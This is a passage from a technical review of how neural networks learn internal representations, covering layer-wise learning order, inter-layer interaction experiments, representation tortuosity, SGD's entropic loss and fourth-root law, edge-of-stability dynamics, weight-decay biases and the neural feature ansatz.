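where $X$ contains the inputs and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. After the averages are subtracted, this is large when the unit's activity differs a lot from one answer to another. For addition modulo an odd number $M$, with units that square their input, Tian proved that every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency. Roughly $M\log M$ of the $M^2$ possible sums are enough to preserve these maxima. So for this task, one can derive the hidden features from the data.

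Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, reached a similar result for cross-entropy loss and small initial weights. In their approximation, each frequency within a unit grows almost independently, and weight decay eliminates those that start too weak. When they replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones and used no weight decay, the network memorized everything and failed on new sums. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it generalized and ignored the false labels, but with 0.001 it didn't converge.

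The third stage of Tian's account begins when the hidden units are no longer close to random. Units with similar activity push each other apart, and the error signal concentrates on features the network has not yet learned.

### Do the two orders conflict?

For deeper networks, Tian only sketches the argument. The output layer again learns first, and its signal then travels down through layers that are still random. The first hidden layer learns next because it is the only one that receives the actual input instead of random features of it. The second hidden layer follows once the first provides useful activity, and so on upward.

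Tian's argument loosely fits Raghu and colleagues' findings, possibly including the exception at the top. But it is about when weights begin to learn useful features, while Raghu and colleagues' score shows when representations stop changing. Tian's argument also assumes that later layers learn nothing while an earlier one is learning, which isn't true in general. In the balanced linear networks described earlier, all the layers strengthen a mode together. Kunin and colleagues could make either layer of a small network learn faster by changing the balance of the initial weights. So it would be a mistake to treat any one order as a general law of deep networks.

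Some evidence suggests that the output layer sometimes has to be trained first. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyzes a simple transformer in which attention, the part that selects information from the input, can be trained separately from the output layer. For some targets, updating attention once and then training the output layer provably fails, but training the output layer both before and after the attention update succeeds. The order seems to matter most in narrow, shallow models.

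However, the hidden layers can learn before the output layer finishes fitting the data. Tian set the initial output weights to exactly zero, which removes the random part of the first error signal. This sped up feature learning, by as much as ten times in deeper networks.

### What happens when one layer gets a push?

The order in which layers form doesn't show that one layer influences another. Measuring influence requires changing a layer and comparing the result with an unchanged network. In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) did this at many points in training.

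In the forward pass, layer 2 affects layer 4 only through layer 3. But in training, every layer's update is computed from the same output error, so a change in layer 2 can directly alter the next update of layer 5. It therefore isn't obvious which layers should respond most when one layer changes.

Lee trained 512 networks with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and another 512 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step. Each network had five layers of weights, with 256 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and learned addition modulo 113 from 40% of the possible sums. Every step used all the training examples.

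At a chosen step, Lee copied a network and altered one layer of the copy over 32 updates. This raised the stable rank of the layer's weight matrix, mostly by weakening its strongest singular direction (a pattern that links a direction of incoming activity to a direction of output). The alteration changed layers trained with AdamW by 10% of their size and layers trained with SGLD by an estimated 6–17%. Lee then trained the copy and the original under identical conditions, including the same random noise.

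Another layer's response is the difference in its stable rank between the two networks, divided by the change in the pushed layer. Lee combined the responses in both directions for each pair of layers and left out the first layer because its input never changes. The table shows the results 511 steps after a push began. "Ordered by distance" means neighboring layers responded most on average, layers two apart less, and layers three apart least. The last three rows average Lee's figures for the individual pairs.

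| | AdamW | SGLD |
|---|---|---|
| Networks ordered by distance, pushes up to step 15,000 | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Networks ordered by distance, pushes from step 60,000 | 99.6% | 92.1% |
| Late response, neighbors | 5.65% | 1.51% |
| Late response, two layers apart | 4.66% | 1.06% |
| Late response, three layers apart | 2.65% | 0.50% |

Three unrelated numbers would fall in this order about one time in six, so the order is only somewhat more common than chance in the early networks. One step after the start of a late push, the same order already held in 97.5% of the AdamW networks and 82.4% of the SGLD networks. But the responses at that step were tiny, about 0.11% for neighbors with AdamW and 0.014% with SGLD.

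The pattern is very consistent, but distance itself has a small effect. With AdamW, the only pair three layers apart includes layer 5, which responds weakly. The response between layers 2 and 4 is 6.42%, only slightly less than the 6.93% between layers 2 and 3, and about twice the 3.10% between layers 4 and 5. Lee therefore adjusted for each layer's overall strength. Neighbors still responded more than layers two apart in 99.4% of the AdamW networks, but in only 72.7% of the SGLD networks. The typical difference was 6–7%.

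The SGLD results also depend on how Lee filtered out networks whose accuracy crashed. Roughly every 1,700 to 3,000 steps, the training accuracy of an SGLD network fell from 100% to about 20%, then recovered within a few hundred steps. In most of the crashes that Lee examined, the curvature of the loss had just become too high for gradient steps of that size to remain stable. Lee discarded a pair of networks from the moment either one's training accuracy fell below 50%. This removed 52% of the SGLD copies by 511 steps, and only 165 of the 512 networks had enough surviving copies for the SGLD percentages in the first two rows. The survivors may be unusually stable. The one-step measurement is a useful check because it loses only 3% of the copies and includes all 512 networks. With AdamW, pushes caused such a crash in only 206 of 128,000 copies.

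### Why neighbors respond most

Pushing one layer can affect another layer's gradient either by changing the error at the output or by changing how signals pass between the layers. Lee calculated both effects and found that the second was at most 2% of the size of the first with AdamW, and between 5% and 16% with SGLD. A layer therefore responds mainly when it can change the outputs in the same way as the pushed layer did.

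Neighboring layers can do this when their strongest patterns line up, meaning that the strongest output direction of one is the strongest input direction of the next. The signal along the shared direction is then

$$\sigma_{\ell+1}\,\sigma_\ell\,a(x),$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ and $\sigma_{\ell+1}$ are the strengths of the two patterns and $a(x)$ is the incoming activity. This works like the two-weight network from the first section. If a push reduces $\sigma_\ell$, gradient descent can repair the output by increasing $\sigma_{\ell+1}$. Layers further apart act alike only if every pair between them lines up, so some of the similarity is lost at each step.

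Lee measured how well the two directions lined up using the absolute cosine between them, which is about 0.05 for unrelated patterns. In the AdamW networks, this cosine rose from around 0.4 at step 10,000 to nearly 1 by step 50,000, and the response between neighbors rose with it. At step 20,000, networks whose directions lined up better also had stronger responses, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation disappeared later, when almost all the AdamW networks had lined up. In the SGLD networks, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.62.

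These correlations are weaker evidence than the pushes. A pushed copy differs from its original only because of the push, so comparing the two measures the push's influence directly. Lee instead compared networks that happened to differ in their line-up. The link remained after Lee adjusted for the layers' stable ranks, their sizes and the training loss, and the derivation gives a reason for it, but something else could still affect both quantities.

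Weight decay lines up neighboring layers by shrinking the difference that linear networks would otherwise conserve:

$$D = W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell W_\ell^\top$$

At Lee's SGLD settings, weight decay alone would reduce $D$ to about 37% of its value every 5,000 steps.

ReLU units can prevent this by adding a term to the change in $D$. For hidden units $k$ and $l$, that term depends on

$$K_{kl} = \frac1N\sum_x e_k(x)\,z_l(x)\,\big(m_l(x)-m_k(x)\big).$$

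Here $e_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to unit $k$'s activity, $z_l$ is unit $l$'s summed input, and $m$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. If two units always switch on and off together, the expression is zero, and weight decay can line up the patterns that involve them.

This helps explain why layers 2 and 3 of the SGLD networks were an exception and never aligned. Much more of the strongest output pattern fell on silent units in layer 2 (0.57 on a measure of this overlap) than in layer 3 (0.05) or layer 4 (0.18).

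The explanation is less complete for AdamW, because the derivation holds only approximately, and only from step 30,000, after most of the alignment has formed. All 1,024 networks used weight decay, so the evidence for its role comes from the equations rather than from a comparison with networks trained without it.

Local interaction doesn't seem to depend on grokking. Fourteen AdamW networks fitted their training data but never exceeded 3% accuracy on new sums, and in all 14 the interactions between layers were ordered by distance at 511 steps. The evidence comes from one arithmetic task and one small architecture. It also applies only to the strongest patterns, since changes along random patterns in different layers affected the outputs in almost unrelated ways. Lee measured changes in weight matrices, so the experiment doesn't show how far each layer's representation moved.

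### The path a representation takes

Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, followed the representation itself. At each checkpoint, Krishnagopal computed the covariance matrix of a hidden layer and divided it by the total variance. The resulting matrix $\rho$ shows how the layer distributes its variation among directions, regardless of the overall scale. The Bures distance measures how different two such matrices are:

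$$d(\rho,\rho') = \sqrt{2-2\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{\sqrt{\rho}\,\rho'\sqrt{\rho}}}.$$

Tortuosity is the length of the path divided by the distance between its ends:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_t d(\rho_t,\rho_{t+1})}{d(\rho_{\text{start}},\rho_{\text{end}})}.$$

A direct path has a tortuosity of 1. The linear network from the second section, with modes of strength 3 and 1, takes an indirect path. Its two hidden directions start with equal variance, shift to about 96% and 4% of the total while the strong mode is ahead, and end at 75% and 25%. The two parts of this path have lengths of 0.58 and 0.33, and the direct distance from start to end is 0.26, so the tortuosity is about 3.5.

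Krishnagopal found that tortuosity rose with the number of input factors that a network had to combine. In the simplest tasks, the network reported the signs of the first one, two, three or four inputs. Reporting more signs also increases the number of classes, so in other tasks the network reported only whether the number of positive signs was odd or even. The image tasks used the same odd-or-even rule for the position and size of a drawn shape, or for whether each of up to three photographs showed an animal.

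| Factors combined | Report each sign | Odd or even, stopped at 75% accuracy | Odd or even, 300 updates | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 3.01 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 2.88 | 4.93 | 4.41 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 3.15 | 7.13 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 4.18 | 5.14 | – | – |

The two middle columns compare networks trained to the same accuracy and networks trained for the same number of updates. Matching accuracy makes the comparison of path lengths unfair, because the one-factor task needed about two passes through the data and the four-factor task needed 175. Matching updates fixes that but leaves the networks at different accuracies. The trend appears in both cases, which makes it fairly convincing. But high tortuosity alone isn't enough to show that a task combines many factors, since the linear network reached 3.5 without combining any.

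In 120 new runs, Krishnagopal also found that representations that had taken less direct paths changed more during 30 further passes through the data. With the number of factors held fixed, each standard deviation of tortuosity (how indirect the path was) was associated with 0.87 standard deviations more drift later. Tortuosity also predicted how much the representation moved after small random changes to the weights, with a coefficient of 0.51. The distance between the start and end of the path predicted neither the later drift nor the movement after weight changes.

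This correlation may have a fairly ordinary explanation. A representation that is still moving when the measurement ends will have a longer path and will probably keep moving. The analysis controlled for the number of factors but not for how fast the representation was moving at the end.

Krishnagopal changed tortuosity directly, using an optimizer that favors updates that reduce the loss a lot while moving the representation little. Over 30 paired runs that stopped at the same validation accuracy, tortuosity averaged 1.90 with this optimizer, 2.08 with SGD and 2.66 with Adam. The new optimizer took a more direct path than Adam but needed more steps, 66 against 47.

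These networks were tiny, and the optimizers could adjust their weights along only 24 random directions. With 36 and 48 directions, the reduction relative to Adam fell to 19% and 17%. The experiment shows that an optimizer can make the path more direct, but it didn't test whether a more direct path makes the finished representation more stable. Krishnagopal measured later drift only in the separate set of 120 runs.

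## When many internal solutions fit equally well, which does training choose?

The two-weight networks in the first section both learned to give exactly the right output, but their hidden activities ended at 1.00 and 0.40. Under gradient flow, the starting weights alone determined this difference. Real training takes finite steps, usually computed from small random batches, and this combination can keep moving the weights long after the loss has stopped falling. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out where the weights end up in a task simple enough to solve on paper.

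### Learning to leave the input alone

Their network is a linear residual network with two layers, each of which adds a correction to its input:

$$f(x) = (I+W_2)(I+W_1)\,x.$$

The inputs have $d$ independent features with variance 1, and each target is the input plus random noise, $y = x+\varepsilon$. Nothing in the input predicts the noise, so the best possible output is $x$ itself. Setting both weight matrices to zero achieves this, since each layer then passes on its input unchanged.

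There are infinitely many other solutions. The effective layers are $M_1 = I+W_1$ and $M_2 = I+W_2$. The output is $x$ whenever $M_2M_1 = I$, so $M_1$ can be any invertible matrix as long as $M_2$ is its inverse. The hidden representation $M_1x$ therefore has the same freedom as in the linear networks of the first section.

With a single feature and noise of variance 1, the solutions form the curve $m_1m_2 = 1$. Arditi and colleagues trained this network with SGD, using one new example per step and a learning rate of 0.01. The weights quickly reached the curve, where gradient flow would have stopped. They then drifted slowly along it until both were close to 1 or, from some starting points, both close to −1.

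The noise explains the drift. On the curve, the average gradient is zero, but the gradient for a single example isn't, because the network still makes an error of $\varepsilon$. For the squared error $\ell = (y-m_2m_1x)^2$ (without the factor of ½ used earlier), the two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_1} = -2\,\varepsilon x\,m_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_2} = -2\,\varepsilon x\,m_1.$$

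Since $\varepsilon^2x^2$ averages 1, the expected squared gradient is

$$4\,(m_1^2+m_2^2) = 4\Big(m_1^2+\frac{1}{m_1^2}\Big).$$

This equals 8 at $m_1 = 1$ and 17 at $m_1 = 2$. SGD ended up at the minima, $m_1 = 1$ and $m_1 = -1$.

The conservation law from the second section shows why the weights move toward these points. Gradient flow conserves $m_1^2-m_2^2$, but a finite step doesn't. If the error on an example is $r$, SGD adds $2\eta rx\,m_2$ to $m_1$ and $2\eta rx\,m_1$ to $m_2$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

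$$\big(m_1^2-m_2^2\big)_{\text{new}} = \big(1-4\eta^2r^2x^2\big)\big(m_1^2-m_2^2\big).$$

With small steps, every error therefore shrinks the imbalance a little. This stops once the network fits the data, unless the targets are noisy, in which case it continues indefinitely. On the curve, each step multiplies the imbalance by $1-4\eta^2$ on average, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the average imbalance falls to about 37% of its value every 2,500 steps.

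### The entropic loss

The same idea works for any network, although only approximately. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta g$. Gradient flow lasting the same time $\eta$ moves them by

$$-\eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$$

plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. Adding a term $\eta R$ to the loss would add $-\eta^2\nabla R$ to the flow's movement, which cancels the mismatch if $\nabla R = \tfrac12 Hg$. The function $R = \tfrac14\|g\|^2$ has exactly this gradient. A finite step on $\mathcal L$ is therefore very close to gradient flow on $\mathcal L + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$.

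SGD takes each step on the loss $\ell_{\mathcal B}$ of one minibatch. Applying the correction to each minibatch and averaging gives the entropic loss, which Arditi and colleagues credit to a 2025 paper by Ziyin, Xu and Chuang:

$$F = \mathcal L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\ell_{\mathcal B}\|^2.$$

For batches of $B$ independent examples, the expectation splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\ell_{\mathcal B}\|^2 = \|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2 + \frac1B\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\ell-\nabla\mathcal L\|^2.$$

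The first part comes from the finite step alone, and the second comes from minibatch noise. When the average gradient is zero, the extra term in the entropic loss reduces to $\tfrac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell\|^2$.

In the one-feature network with $\eta = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, this term is 0.02 at $m_1 = 1$ and 0.0425 at $m_1 = 2$. Both are tiny compared with the unavoidable loss of 1 from the noise. But the ordinary loss is the same everywhere on the curve, so it does not counteract even small differences in this term.

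### The fourth-root law

With several features, the noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose it has variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, with an average of 1, and the first layer stretches that direction by $a_i$. The second layer then has to multiply it by $1/a_i$, and the entropic term becomes

$$\frac{\eta d}{B}\sum_i\Big(a_i^2+\frac{\lambda_i}{a_i^2}\Big).$$

The two parts come from different layers. A large $a_i$ means large hidden activity, which makes the second layer's gradients large. A small $a_i$ means the second layer has a large weight in that direction, and the backward pass uses the same weight to carry the noise down to the first layer. The best compromise is

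$$a_i = \lambda_i^{1/4}.$$

For noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the first layer's singular values should be about 1.12 and 0.80, and the second layer's should be 0.89 and 1.26. The hidden layer therefore represents the direction with noisier targets at a larger scale, even though the target function treats both directions alike. The expected squared gradient is 30.4 for this solution, only 5% lower than the 32 for the solution with zero weights.

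Arditi and colleagues proved that the best solutions satisfy $M_1^\top M_1 = \Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. This condition determines how much the first layer stretches each direction, but not how the hidden layer is rotated. If the noise is equal in all directions, $M_1$ can be any orthogonal matrix, meaning one that only rotates or reflects.

### Does SGD reach these solutions?

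The derivation finds the lowest points of the entropic loss among networks that compute the identity. It doesn't prove that SGD reaches them, so Arditi and colleagues tested this by training networks with up to 16 features, often for more than a million steps.

With equal noise and no weight decay, the effective layers in all 16 runs were nearly orthogonal, and the random start influenced which orthogonal matrix they reached. With unequal noise, the singular values closely followed the fourth-root law. The law does not include the learning rate or batch size, and it held across nine combinations of the two, with average errors in $M_1^\top M_1$ between 0.5% and 4.8%. Assuming $M_1 = I$ would have given an error of 58.5%.

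Weight decay here pulls $W_1$ and $W_2$ toward zero, and so pulls the effective layers toward the identity. With equal noise, this removes the freedom to rotate, and the layers did end close to the identity. Some runs with large initial weights ended at a reflection instead, because no continuous path through the solutions connects reflections to the identity. With unequal noise, weight decay competes with the entropic term. For a penalty of $\gamma(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2)$, the predicted stretch solves

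$$(\gamma+\kappa)\,a_i^4-\gamma a_i^3+\gamma a_i-(\gamma+\kappa\lambda_i) = 0, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta d}{B}.$$

| Weight decay $\gamma$ | Stretch where noise is 1.6 | Stretch where noise is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Equal to $\kappa$ | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 10 times $\kappa$ | 1.02 | 0.97 |

The trained networks, which covered a wider range of noise levels, closely matched this equation. According to the equation, when the noise is unequal, no finite amount of weight decay makes the layers exactly equal to the identity.

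In deeper networks, the theory predicts that only the first and last layers scale different directions by different amounts. With three layers and the same two noise levels, the first layer scales the two directions by 1.13 and 0.80, the middle layer scales both by 0.98, and the last layer undoes the difference. Networks with three, four and five layers all showed this pattern, which gives every hidden layer the same geometry up to overall size and rotation. In the balanced linear networks described earlier, by contrast, each layer contributes an equal share of the stretching.

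In the most surprising test, Arditi and colleagues changed only how the weights were written. They replaced each $W_\ell$ with a product of two square matrices, $A_\ell B_\ell$, which can represent exactly the same functions. By the chain rule, the gradient for $A_\ell$ contains $B_\ell$ as a factor, and vice versa. If both are zero, all gradients are zero for every example, however noisy the targets are, so the entropic term is also zero. They proved that it is zero at no other solution. In training, the products shrank to nearly zero without weight decay, while the directly written weights stayed far from zero.

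The collapse also occurred with ReLU units. The table shows the average size of the corrections relative to the input, summed over two layers, when the noise was equal in all directions.

| | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix per layer | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Product of two matrices | 0.0016 | 0.0028 |

All four kinds of network computed the identity to within 1%, so this large difference in internal structure made almost no difference to the output. The ReLU result is purely an observation, since the theory covers only linear networks.

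The fourth-root law assumes that the input features vary equally. Arditi and colleagues derived a more general formula for features that vary unequally, but it was less accurate when the main directions of variation in the inputs didn't line up with those of the noise. Smaller learning rates didn't remove the error, which grew as the variances became more unequal, and they don't know why. This matters because there is no reason for the two sets of directions to line up in natural data. The experiments were also limited to a constant learning rate and an endless supply of fresh examples, without momentum or Adam.

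### What if the noise runs out?

A large network trained on a fixed dataset can often fit every example exactly, including the noise. With squared loss, each example's gradient is then zero, so the entropic term no longer distinguishes between solutions and any selection has to happen earlier in training.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues argue that a large learning rate prolongs this earlier period. A common schedule keeps the learning rate high for a while and then lowers it. While the rate is high, the training loss often stops falling because the weights bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss. They show that SGD is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random errors added to the labels, and that the variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss, so the noise stays high as long as the loss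 does.

They could work out the noise's effect in a simple model, a diagonal linear network, which computes $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$ and so gives each input feature its own pair of weights. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $v_i$ and the gradient for $v_i$ to $u_i$, just as with the matrix products above. Noise of this kind tends to shrink weights. For example, a number that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% has lost 1%. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinking for features that help the fit, while the weights on the other features shrink toward zero. Earlier work had proved this for a similar process, under assumptions that make the sparsest solution recoverable.

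For general networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues only conjecture that the noise shrinks gradients the network doesn't need. In a ReLU network, each unit would then respond to fewer inputs, and units that respond similarly would merge. The researchers therefore measured the average share of a layer's units that are both active and distinct, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as a single unit.

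The experiments used DenseNets, a type of deep convolutional network, with three image datasets, batches of 256 and no weight decay. Near the output, the share was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with large ones. Keeping the learning rate high for longer gave sparser features and lower test error. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or altered copies of the images, the test error was about 60% with a small learning rate and 35% with a large one.

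The comparison between small and large learning rates is hard to interpret because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that small rates left the early and middle layers of residual networks very close to their random initialization. Part of the difference may therefore reflect lazy versus rich training. The comparison between shorter and longer high-rate phases is better evidence because all of those networks took large steps. But longer phases also changed other things, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say it is not yet known whether sparser features cause the lower test error.

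In the diagonal networks, neither full-batch gradient descent with large steps nor SGD with small steps generally found the sparsest solution. Simon and colleagues cite two later papers, by Barsbey and colleagues and by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (both 2025), on how training settings affect the compressibility of trained networks. Compressibility is a related property, but a network can be compressible without having sparse activity.

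### Large steps without noise

Full-batch training has no minibatch noise, but its step size can still influence which solution it reaches. This effect depends on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. For the loss $\tfrac12Sx^2$, which has sharpness $S$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, so $x$ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude by 10%. The magnitude grows whenever the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

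*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how gradient descent can enter such a region and leave it again without diverging. Sharpness tends to rise during training, for reasons nobody has fully explained. In an image-recognition transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, it reached $2/\eta = 200$ after about 2,900 steps. The weights started to oscillate and the loss rose, but then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. This cycle repeated, with the sharpness staying near $2/\eta$ while the loss fell over the long run, a regime called the edge of stability.

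The oscillations themselves bring the sharpness down. Let $\bar w$ be the center of the oscillation, $u$ its direction and $x$ the current displacement. Expanding the gradient gives

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\bar w+xu) \approx \nabla\mathcal L(\bar w)+x\,S\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$, so it averages to zero. The last term contains $x^2$, so it doesn't cancel. Each step therefore also moves the weights toward lower sharpness, more strongly when the oscillation is larger.

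Cohen and colleagues averaged over the oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow. When one direction is oscillating, it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\Big[\nabla\mathcal L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla\mathcal L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

The flow uses the only value of $\sigma^2$, the average squared size of the oscillation, that keeps the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$. This makes it equivalent to gradient flow without any movement that would change the sharpness. A more general version handles several oscillating directions.

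The derivation isn't a rigorous proof, but the flow stayed close to the actual weights over long training runs, while ordinary gradient flow moved away from them. Cohen and colleagues found that the first part of the entropic loss, $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$, slightly improved predictions before the edge of stability but failed at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

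The one-feature identity network shows how a limit on sharpness differs from the effect of noise. On the solution curve, the sharpness is $2(m_1^2+m_2^2)$, which is 4 at $m_1 = 1$ and 8.5 at $m_1 = 2$. The sharpness is half the expected squared gradient, so both are lowest at the same points. But at a learning rate of 0.01, any sharpness up to 200 is stable, so full-batch gradient descent on the average loss could stop anywhere between about $m_1 = 0.1$ and $m_1 = 10$, while SGD drifts to $m_1 = 1$.

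The best solution can even differ between the two. With noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the fourth-root solution has a sharpness of about 5.7, compared with 4 for orthogonal layers. Minibatch noise thus moves the weights to a sharper solution than necessary. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Xu and colleagues also found that unequal noise can lead to sharper solutions. SGD therefore does not always favor flat solutions.

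The central flow describes the weights, but its effect on hidden representations is unknown. Simon and colleagues list this among the field's open questions, along with why sharpness rises and why limiting it sometimes improves generalization. Flatness can't fully explain the improvement, since Andriushchenko and colleagues cite experiments in which full-batch training with large steps found flat solutions that generalized badly.

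### What does weight decay prefer?

Weight decay can select between solutions even with tiny steps and no noise, because it adds a penalty to the loss. For plain SGD, it is equivalent to L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of all squared weights. *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, by Jacot, Golikov and colleagues, rewrites this penalty in terms of hidden representations.

Let $Z_\ell$ contain the summed inputs to layer $\ell$ for every training example, and let $Z^\sigma_\ell$ contain the activations they produce. Many weight matrices can turn $Z^\sigma_{\ell-1}$ into $Z_\ell$, and the one with the smallest squared weights is $Z_\ell\,(Z^\sigma_{\ell-1})^+$, where the plus sign again denotes the pseudoinverse. The best achievable loss with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ is therefore the minimum of

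$$\mathcal L(Z_L)+\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|Z_\ell\,(Z^\sigma_{\ell-1})^+\big\|_F^2.$$

The weights no longer appear, and each hidden representation interacts only with its neighbors. The term for layer $\ell$ pulls $Z_\ell$ toward zero, because smaller activity takes smaller weights to produce. The term for the next layer pushes $Z_\ell$ away from zero, because amplifying a weak signal takes large weights. Jacot and colleagues call these forces attraction and repulsion.

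Suppose one direction has strength 1 in the input and must have strength 3 in the output of a linear network with one hidden layer. If its hidden strength is $z$, the penalty on the weights is $z^2+(3/z)^2$. This is 10 for $z = 1$ or $z = 3$, and 6 for $z = \sqrt3$. In general, the penalty is lowest when each layer of a linear network multiplies a direction's strength by the same factor. Gradient flow reaches the same balanced solutions from small initial weights, but with the penalty, the initialization doesn't matter.

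Keeping the sum of squared weights small also favors using few directions, and more strongly in deeper networks. In a linear network with $L$ weight matrices, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a direction of strength $u$ is $L\,u^{2/L}$. The table compares one direction of strength 5 with two directions of strengths 3 and 4, which have the same total squared strength.

| Weight matrices | One direction (5) | Two directions (3 and 4) | Ratio |
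|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 25.7 | 1.86 |

As depth increases, the ratio approaches 2. The L2 penalty then depends almost entirely on the number of directions rather than their strengths, which gives L2 regularization its low-rank bias.

For ReLU networks, Jacot and colleagues proved a weaker kind of simplicity. With $N$ training examples, a network can achieve any local minimum of the regularized loss with at most $N(N+1)$ units in each hidden layer. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 42 handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s. The representations clustered by digit, and the units in each layer fell into about three groups with proportional activity. A single unit could replace each group without changing the output. The theorem's limit for 42 examples is 1,806 units per layer, which is far too loose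 to explain why there were so few groups.

Both results describe the minima of the regularized loss, but they don't show which minimum training reaches or how long it takes. They are also for networks without residual connections. In the identity network, the same penalty pulls each effective layer toward the identity, which scales every direction equally. The effect of weight decay on a representation therefore depends on what a layer computes when its weights are zero.

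### Predictions for a change of settings

The table sets out what each account predicts. The first two rows apply to the identity task with unequal noise.

| Account | Higher learning rate | Larger batch | More weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic loss, no weight decay | Same solution in fewer steps | Same solution in more steps | – |
| Entropic loss, with weight decay | Layers further from the identity | Layers closer to the identity | Layers closer to the identity |
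| Sparse-feature conjecture | Sparser features | Less sparse features | No direct prediction |
| Central flow | Lower limit on sharpness | Applies only to full batches | No separate prediction |
| L2 minimum | No change | No change | Fewer directions |

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size would distinguish some of these accounts. The entropic loss predicts the same solution in half as many steps, because the number of steps the drift takes is proportional to $B/\eta^2$. This agrees with the scaling rule in the first section. But doubling the learning rate halves the limit on sharpness in full-batch training, so the rule must fail when batches are large enough and the sharpness reaches its limit. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about theories that treat SGD as a smooth path with random noise, since these theories reduce to gradient flow without the noise.

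We can now calculate how raising the batch size from 32 to 512, the example from the first section, changes a layer's effective rank in the identity network with noise variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Suppose the weight decay $\gamma$ equals $\eta d/B$ at the smaller batch size. The larger batch then makes the noise 16 times weaker relative to weight decay, the two stretches change from 1.09 and 0.88 to about 1.02 and 0.98, and the effective rank rises from 1.99 to 2.00. Without weight decay, the final effective rank would stay at 1.97, but the network would take about 16 times as many steps to reach it. We can't calculate the change for a deep ReLU network on natural images from any of these accounts. Cohen and colleagues leave extending the central flow to minibatch training as an open question.

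## Do trained weights follow a general rule?

Some researchers have looked for regularities in trained networks. Simon and colleagues compare these regularities to the laws of Kepler and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement before they could derive them.

Most of this work concerns a layer's Gram matrix, $W^\top W$. If a layer receives activity $h$ and computes $z = Wh$, then for any two inputs

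$$z\cdot z' = h^\top (W^\top W)\,h'.$$

The Gram matrix therefore determines the geometry of the layer's summed inputs, given the incoming activity. With a formula for this matrix, we could infer which distinctions a layer amplifies and which it ignores.

### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed such a formula, the neural feature ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer.) For a network with output $f$ and $n$ training examples, it is

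$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_h f(x_i)\,\nabla_h f(x_i)^\top\Big)^{\alpha},$$

where $\nabla_h f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activity entering the layer. The matrix in parentheses is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change in activity changes the output most. According to the ansatz, these are also the directions to which the layer gives the most weight. The original version had $\alpha = 1$, while *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) and other later papers use ½.

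Suppose a linear network with one hidden layer receives two features and has learned to output $3x_1$, so the second feature has no effect. The gradient is $(3, 0)$ for every input, and the AGOP has 9 and 0 on its diagonal. With $\alpha = ½$, the Gram matrix should be proportional to a matrix with 3 and 0 on its diagonal. The zero means no hidden unit has any weight on the second feature, so two inputs that differ only in that feature get the same hidden representation.

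Fitting the data doesn't guarantee this. Adding a hidden unit with a weight of 1 on the second feature and no outgoing weight would leave the output the same but change the Gram matrix's diagonal to 3 and 1. Gradient flow can leave such a unit in place forever, while weight decay shrinks its weight toward zero.

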